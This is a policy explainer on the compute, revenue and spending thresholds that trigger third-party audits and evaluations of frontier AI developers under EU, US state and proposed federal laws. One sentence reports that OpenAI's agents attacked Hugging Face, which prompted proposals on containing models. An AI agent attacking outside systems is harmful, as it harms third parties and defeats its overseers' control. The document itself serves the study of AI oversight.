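# Compute, Revenue and R&D Spending Thresholds for Mandatory Third-Party Testing of Frontier AI Models

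## What a testing threshold does

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for the companies that build them, and some of these rules would require a company to let an outside body examine its models or safety practices. Most such rules define which companies they cover with a coverage threshold, a numerical test that decides whether a model or developer falls under a legal duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the request of the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare some quantity with a set value and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields of law also use thresholds. A US bank with $250 billion or more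 in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, while a business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue is exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties.

### Why the numbers stand in for danger

A testing requirement can't cover only the dangerous models, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until somebody has tested them, and lawmakers have to choose whom to test before then.

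Testing every model and then sorting them is not practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. A thorough examination also takes up the developer's staff time and exposes confidential information to outsiders.

So lawmakers look for a quantity that can be determined early and at low cost, and that roughly correlates with danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) rejects several more direct measures because risk estimates and capability tests are hard to carry out and come late, and the number of users is unknown until after release. It proposes using the amount of computation used in training as an "initial filter", followed by closer examination of the models it selects. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long taken a similar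 approach in its ecological risk assessments, first checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then studying the risk in depth.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance rather than inputs, because capabilities are more directly related to risk. Their definition covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). They acknowledge that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and they think this helps explain why regulation relies on computation, revenue and spending.

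### Computation, revenue and spending

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a computer. Training is the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, as it works through large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. (Rules differ on which stages of training go into the total.)

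The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much, although the two look almost alike. The midpoint between them on an ordinary scale is 5.5 × 10^25.

The legal cutoffs count total operations, but they are easy to confuse with speeds because chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, wrongly explains the cutoffs as operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need roughly 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations.

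Heim and Koessler connect training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk because people can misuse them for worse things and will also rely on them more. Each correlation is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

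Revenue and spending describe the company instead of the model. A rule can count all of a company's sales revenue or only AI-derived revenue, which comes from AI products and services. AI R&D spending is the money a company puts into developing AI, and each rule has to define what that includes. One advantage of a company-size test is that it spares firms that could not afford to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that a fixed cutoff on models catches more of them every year as training runs grow, until it reaches small firms that lack the means to comply, whereas the concept of a corporate entity will become outdated more slowly.

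*The California Report* cautions against ordinary company-size tests. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, and OpenAI and Anthropic may also be fairly small by head count. A test based on total size could therefore miss important developers while catching a huge retailer or manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. This objection applies much less to a test based on AI R&D spending, which a large company with a small AI project would not meet.

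### Missed risk and needless coverage

Whatever quantity lawmakers choose, a threshold can go wrong in two ways. It can leave a dangerous model or developer uncovered (missed risk) or cover a harmless one (needless coverage). Brundage and colleagues call these errors "false negatives" and "false positives", and they count both weak scrutiny and no scrutiny of a dangerous company as errors.

A hypothetical example shows how the two errors are related. Suppose there are five models and we already know which ones are dangerous, though real lawmakers can't know this.

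| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | In truth | Cutoff at 10^26 | Cutoff at 5 × 10^25 | Cutoff at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, a general-purpose model that can plan cyberattacks | 3 × 10^26 | Dangerous | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch, a translation model | 6 × 10^25 | Harmless | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar, a model with expert knowledge of viruses | 4 × 10^25 | Dangerous | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
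| Elm, a customer-service model | 2 × 10^25 | Harmless | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fir, a spelling tutor | 5 × 10^24 | Harmless | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A compute cutoff of 10^26 covers no harmless models, but it misses Cedar, which is dangerous. A cutoff of 10^25 catches Cedar but also covers Birch and Elm, whose developers would then pay for tests that find nothing. The compromise cutoff between these two is the worst option here, because it misses Cedar and still covers Birch. A cutoff of 3 × 10^25 would catch Cedar and spare Elm, but it would still cover Birch. No cutoff sorts all five models correctly, because Birch is harmless but used more compute than Cedar, so any cutoff low enough to catch Cedar also covers Birch. To separate them, a lawmaker needs some further fact about the models.

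California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large models it targeted, or more so.

How to weigh the two errors is partly a matter of values. Someone who thinks a single missed model could help cause a mass-casualty attack will accept a lot of needless testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a small start-up unable to bear even a light audit might not launch its product, which will matter more to someone worried about competition. Needless testing can also reduce safety. Brundage and colleagues warn that if a low threshold gives auditors more work than they can do well, it encourages them to "churn out" poor audits. Some of those would be audits of dangerous developers. As one remedy, they discuss letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, though they expect some imprecision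 to remain.

### Three kinds of third-party testing

In third-party testing, an outside body examines a developer's models or safeguards. The term covers three different jobs, and a threshold's effect depends largely on which of them it triggers.

Two of the jobs concern a company's safety framework, a document in which a developer says which severe risks it watches for and what it will do about them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. A framework might, for example, promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain mark.

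In a model evaluation, outside testers work directly with the model. They ask it about pathogens, try to bypass its refusals, and report what it can do and how well its safeguards work.

A compliance auditor checks whether a company kept its promise. The auditor reads test records, interviews staff and finds out whether anyone released a model that scored above the limit the company had set. The auditor doesn't judge whether that limit was sensible, so a company that set it absurdly high could pass every year. A vague framework causes a different problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about their safeguards are often not specific enough for an outsider to confirm or refute.

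In an adequacy assessment, unlike in the audit, the assessor judges whether the mark is low enough, whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model, and whether the safeguards would contain the risk. Of the three, this assessment requires the most judgement because there is no settled standard for how much risk is acceptable, and two competent assessors could disagree.

(Usage varies between authors. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for an examination that both confirms a company's claims and judges its practices, so it is worth checking what a given text means by the word.)

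Outside reviews such as compliance audits and adequacy assessments differ in cost and depth, so a law can attach them to different thresholds, and a developer would want to know which review each threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Homewood and colleagues give a reason for caution even with compliance reviews, since some costs stay the same however narrow the review and so weigh most on small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, appears to set different thresholds for the two reviews. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter essay by the commentator Amuse on X, large developers would face a yearly compliance audit and only very large ones an adequacy assessment. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial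 Intelligence Act* describes an earlier draft, from June 2026, in which outside verifiers would do both for the same group of large developers.

None of the three by itself determines whether a model may go on sale. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, criticizes both of those federal texts for this. Under the July bill, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can then restrict the model, but nobody has to judge before each release whether the public should get it.

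A law may impose a lighter duty than these, requiring a developer to publish its safety framework or report what tests it ran without having an outsider check either. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found that all of them included a duty or commitment to publish, but they differed on outside evaluation. California and New York each dropped mandatory outside evaluation before their bills became law, and ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement. A company above the threshold in a frontier AI law may therefore have to publish documents without having to undergo outside evaluation.

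*The California Report* describes publication as valuable but insufficient. Developers can disclose only what they know, and the technology is so new that they do not fully understand its risks.

### What a good threshold needs

Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute, and *The California Report* names three practical considerations for any threshold, along with the need to revise it. The two lists overlap a good deal, and together they give five qualities for judging a threshold.

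- It tracks risk. Those above the line should be likelier to cause grave harm than those below it. Changes in technology can weaken the link. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to gains in capability that come from how people run a model after training, some of which take no extra training compute at all, and concludes that compute cutoffs remain useful only as a pre-screen.
- It is known before release. A developer can estimate training compute while it is still planning and budgeting a training run. It learns a model's test results only once the model exists, and its number of users later still. A duty to protect a model from theft during training is of little use if the company discovers afterwards that the duty applied.
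- It is cheap to measure, and people agree on how. A company can work out training compute from the design of the model or from records of hardware use. Without an agreed method, though, developers and regulators will argue about the sum before they get to the safety of the model.
- It is hard to game. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants to stay below a benchmark score may be able to lower the score and keep the capability. This quality also depends on whether outsiders can check the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that authorities in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on what companies report about their own compute, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying it.
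- It is easy to update. The compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a number can age badly while a legislature is still debating it. *The California Report* wants a way to change the metric altogether as well as its value.

These qualities conflict. Heim and Koessler note that the measures closest to risk are usually the hardest to take. They would let a crude measure trigger cheap and provisional duties, but reserve costly or final ones for a better measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly proposes using a compute cutoff to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, to help decide which further safety measures its developer must take.

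## The thresholds in current laws and bills

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI companies to let outsiders test their models or check their safety practices. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier developers, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits, which begin in 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful models, while outside testing is covered by a voluntary code of practice. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2026.

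The table lists the main tests. "None" means a rule has no test of that kind, and "and" or "or" in the spending column shows how the spending test combines with the revenue test.

| Instrument | Training compute | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside testing | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | None | Outside model evaluation for companies that sign the Code of Practice | In force |
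| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | None | None, only disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | None | None, only disclosure | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Compliance audit every year | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
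| FRONTIER Act, July text: any frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | None | None, only disclosure | Pending; sponsor rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: "large" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in 36 months | And at least $1 billion in 36 months | Compliance audit every year | As above |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: "very large" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in 36 months | And at least $10 billion in 36 months | The yearly audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months | As above |
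| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | None | Government testing before release | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year from AI | Or over $1 billion a year | Independent evaluation, starting within six months of enactment | Company proposal |

### The enacted laws

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has the lowest compute cutoff listed in the table for any enacted law. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough that their failures could do harm across the EU. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The same cutoff applies to companies of all sizes.

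A company whose model crosses the EU's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, which includes adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act lets the company do this work in-house. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They may skip this step if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

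Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new frontier model. If the company and its affiliates (firms under common control with it) together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that depends on transparency.

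In 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups, adding a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to a definition that had been based on compute. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million.

California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk. Their report on each new model must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they can meet this requirement by reporting that none did.

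New York's RAISE Act ended up close to the California law but started with a different test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. Before signing it, the governor negotiated changes that replaced the spending test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Both states apply the revenue test only to the heavier duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so a developer with little revenue still has to publish some information about its models. The New York law also lets companies choose whether to have their models evaluated by outsiders.

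Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. SB 315 is therefore the only one of the three state laws that requires developers to undergo outside review. Tam also mentions Connecticut's narrower 2026 law, which covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

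Two failed state bills help explain why most of these laws require only disclosure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits of developers whose models used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. It was also broader than its successors in other ways. CSIS notes that it placed duties on companies that supply computing power and on the auditors themselves.

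The other bill, Utah's HB 286, was much milder but also failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. High thresholds and light duties were evidently not enough to win over an administration that objected to state regulation of AI in general.

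### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger text, the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (R-California) released on 4 June 2026. The draft's heavier duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that would meet this test.

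The June draft had two revenue tests, though people often describe it as having one. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a company needed gross revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer, a floor the state laws lack. The $500 million test determined who needed outside review. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan assigns that review to a licensed body called an independent verification organisation.

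A threshold based only on revenue would exempt a laboratory that has no sales but enough investors' money to train frontier models, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. This case is realistic because AI companies can raise billions before they have a product.

The draft was split into 11 bills, and its safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. Frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within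 72 hours.

Outside review starts at the next tier. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if, over the same period, they had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The developer has to repeat the calculation on the first day of each month.

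(The July text numbers its definitions but cites them by letter. "Subsection (l)", for instance, is the twelfth definition, that of a frontier model.)

The thresholds cover 36 months, so they look larger than they are beside the annual figures in other laws. The $50 million revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, which almost any company with a commercial AI product would exceed. The $1 billion spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, so whether a company counts as large depends mainly on its spending. The top tier's thresholds average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending. The LessWrong essay estimates that roughly five companies would qualify.

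The change from June to July extended outside review to some companies and exempted others from it. A developer that has trained a frontier model, has $200 million in yearly revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years would have fallen below the June test for outside review, but would meet the July test. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that trained a frontier model while spending only $800 million on AI in three years would have needed outside review under the June test, but would have had to make only the basic disclosures under the July test.

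The disclosure duties in the July text no longer depend on revenue, so they cover laboratories that have none. The LessWrong essay welcomed the text for closing this gap, but the gap remains for outside review, since a large developer must meet both tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion over three years and sold nothing would have to publish reports on its models but would not need an outside audit.

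### What the two federal reviews would involve

A large developer would have to hire a third party with relevant technical expertise for its yearly compliance audit, though the auditor would not need a federal licence. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the company could pay for the audit but could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems needed for the audit, but the company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report would have to explain any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The company would publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

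Very large developers would undergo an adequacy assessment in addition to this audit, because each tier carries the duties of those below it. An independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would have to carry out the assessment. It would examine the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, covering both the models the company uses internally and those it sells. It would have to report at least every six months, and could report more often if it thought the risks warranted it.

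The bill's standard for assessors is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Assessors would have to judge a model's likely benefits as well as its danger, so two who agreed about the danger could still reach different conclusions if only one expected the model to speed up medical research.

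Neither review is the same as a model evaluation. An assessor would have access to the company's systems and could run its own tests. To get a licence, each organisation would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the bill leaves the amount of hands-on testing to that plan. The amount of testing would therefore depend largely on how strict the Commerce Department was in approving these plans.

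The two duties would also have started at different times. If Congress had enacted the July text on 1 March 2027, companies that were already large would have had to arrange their first audit by 1 March 2028. The department would have had until late August 2027 to write the licensing rules. If it had then licensed its first organisation with room for a client on 1 January 2028, very large developers would have had until 1 January 2029 to hire a licensed organisation. They would have had no deadline until the department issued a licence, so a slow or reluctant department could have delayed the assessments indefinitely while the audits went ahead.

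According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, a verification organisation would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary's restrictions on the model would expire after 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. Companies that broke the rules on audits or assessments would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

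### The rewriting of the FRONTIER Act

*US HB9925* (2026), on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on 23 July. In August, one of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a markup (a committee session to amend and vote on a bill) in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted new provisions on containing models, after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

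By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he suggested Congress could combine the pieces of the June draft into one bill for a floor vote in December. The article also says the FRONTIER Act's duties depend on what a system can do, but in the July text they depend on compute, revenue and spending, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the tiers as based on developer size.

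On 19 November, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a new version. In her announcement, carried by the Targeted News Service, she promised that the full text would follow. The text was still not out on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

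The best-documented change is to preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing, and Trahan's office said the targets were the California, New York and Illinois laws. A company could have been freed from Illinois's audit requirement without facing a federal one, for instance if it had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. Under the November outline, state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal law would survive.

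*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Neither the roundup nor Broadband Breakfast reports any change to the compute, revenue or spending tests. The July numbers are therefore the ones to cite, with their date, for the bill as introduced, but the rewritten bill may have different numbers.

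Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Rival bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more direct kind of testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for a government model evaluation before they could put it on the market.

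This bill has no company-size threshold. A developer that crossed 10^26 FLOP would need a government test before release, whereas a developer with small revenue that used the same amount of compute in California would only have to publish a report. Heim and Koessler advise setting higher thresholds for stricter duties, which would favour a higher cutoff here or a second criterion. Hawley and Blumenthal might answer that a company able to pay for such a large training run can also handle the delay of a test, and that a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the firm that built it.

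Two newer bills appeared around the start of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it as a bipartisan measure. A discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to the Targeted News Service. In the Senate, Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

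*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act, mainly on who would do the testing and what power the results would have. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The MONITOR Act, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval for each advanced model before releasing it. All three bills would let the government block a dangerous model and would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

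Some outside audits may begin before Congress passes a bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a new body for policy on "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is much earlier than any in the bills, but it has no basis in statute. Tam describes the administration's approach to AI safety, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as largely voluntary and led by industry.

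### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published its own thresholds, which matter partly because the company would be subject to them. In July 2025, it proposed transparency rules for only the largest developers, with example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual R&D or capital spending. Covered companies would have to publish a safety framework and test results, but would not have to use an outside evaluator.

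Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that exceed at least one of two annual thresholds: $500 million in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The revenue threshold is five times as high as in the 2025 proposal and counts only revenue from AI. The spending threshold is the same but no longer includes capital spending.

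Within six months of enactment, covered developers would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the company's most capable models, an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims, especially those about the level of risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. This combines a model evaluation with much of an adequacy assessment. The company itself would certify each year that it had followed its own rules, with penalties for material misrepresentation. The framework includes no outside compliance audit.

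Anthropic's framework and the July FRONTIER Act are hard to rank by strictness because each covers companies that the other misses. Suppose two laboratories have trained models above 10^26 FLOP. The first has no revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI. Anthropic's framework would subject it to independent evaluation, but the FRONTIER Act would not require outside review because it has no revenue. The second earns $40 million a year and spends $400 million on AI. Over three years it meets both of the Act's tests for a large developer, so the Act would require a yearly audit, but it is well below both of Anthropic's company-size thresholds. The comparison is simpler below 10^26 FLOP, where the FRONTIER Act covers no one.

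The framework's thresholds may not have carried over to the federal bill that Anthropic has since promoted. Politico published a leaked draft of the bill on 16 October. The law firm summary *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) repeats the $500 million and $1 billion figures but attributes them to the June framework. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

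Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline includes independent safety testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators who would work inside companies with "employee-like access".

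## Choosing the compute cutoff

Almost every law and bill described above has a compute cutoff, which is always 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The cutoff determines how many models a testing regime has to handle. Because training methods and budgets keep changing, a fixed cutoff covers a different set of models each year.

### The case for using compute

Lawmakers use training compute mainly because it has tracked capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, concedes that a smaller model sometimes beats a larger one, but points out that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Regulators worry about dangerous abilities that nobody has seen yet, such as real help with designing a biological weapon, and these will probably appear first in the most capable models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds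 for AI Governance*, a law journal article, also expects more capable models to have such abilities. A compute cutoff selects a model for examination without anyone having to guess its dangers in advance, as they must when designing a capability test.

A high compute cutoff can spare most universities and start-ups without mentioning company size, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 FLOP about $7 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final run, not staff or experiments, and assume an optimistic rate of $1.80 an hour for each NVIDIA H100. The protection for smaller developers weakens as chips improve. The machine-learning computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven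 years.

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer that crosses this initial cutoff would have to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. A few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could also start at the cutoff, as long as the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, because a biased hiring system or a model that reveals private data can do harm at any size.

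Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay from the weeks after OpenAI released its o1 model, accepts a narrower version of this case. It calls the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI a "plausible first draft", because the order was basically meant to get four leading companies to talk to the government about their safety plans. But the essay predicts that compute thresholds will be ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs on developers.

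Third-party testing falls between these two cases. A model evaluation is the kind of scrutiny Heim and Koessler want a cutoff to trigger, but it costs a developer much more than a notification. A crude trigger is easier to defend if a developer can be excused from further testing after a reassuring first result. EU law allows something like this through its rebuttable presumption of systemic risk.

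### Where the two numbers came from

The 10^26 figure comes from the executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, or adversarial testing. The order didn't require them to use outside testers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already borrowed the number for SB 1047, and many later state and federal texts kept it.

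The order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered only future models. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was low enough to include an existing model, GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that none of these policies explains why it uses 10^25 or 10^26 instead of a higher or lower number. She thinks the American order probably influenced the European debate. She believes a cutoff should ideally reflect scientific agreement about the scale at which a particular danger appears, but no such agreement exists.

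Heim and Koessler justify each number after the fact by comparing it with the largest models of mid-2024. A cutoff of 10^26 would cover only models larger than any reported by then, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A cutoff of 10^25 also covered the best existing models and let governments check what companies said about them. A cutoff of 10^24 would have given a wide safety margin but burdened many developers whose models would turn out to be harmless.

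A legislator who copies the executive order's cutoff of 10^26 FLOP today would write a broader rule than the original, because training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cutoff of 10^26 now covers models at the frontier, as 10^25 did in 2024, and a cutoff of 10^25 also covers models well below it.

### How many models each cutoff covers

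Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025 and contains 33. Epoch names another 22 that it thinks fall below that threshold but can't rule out. Only two of the 33 have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, so the number above 10^26 could be higher.

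The 33 models come from 12 developers, including the best-known American companies, Huawei, the French start-up Mistral and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Three of the models generate video, and the EU may not treat such models as general-purpose. *The California Report* used DeepSeek, a small but influential company, as an argument against company-size tests. None of the 33 models is from DeepSeek, so a cutoff of 10^25 may well have missed it too.

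Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer has published too little about a model, Epoch often infers its compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, but if that is an underestimate by the same factor, the true figure is above 10^26. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

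No public compute estimates appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its capability index, but that ranking doesn't show which compute cutoffs they crossed. Anyone drafting a bill should look for newer estimates before relying on the 2025 counts.

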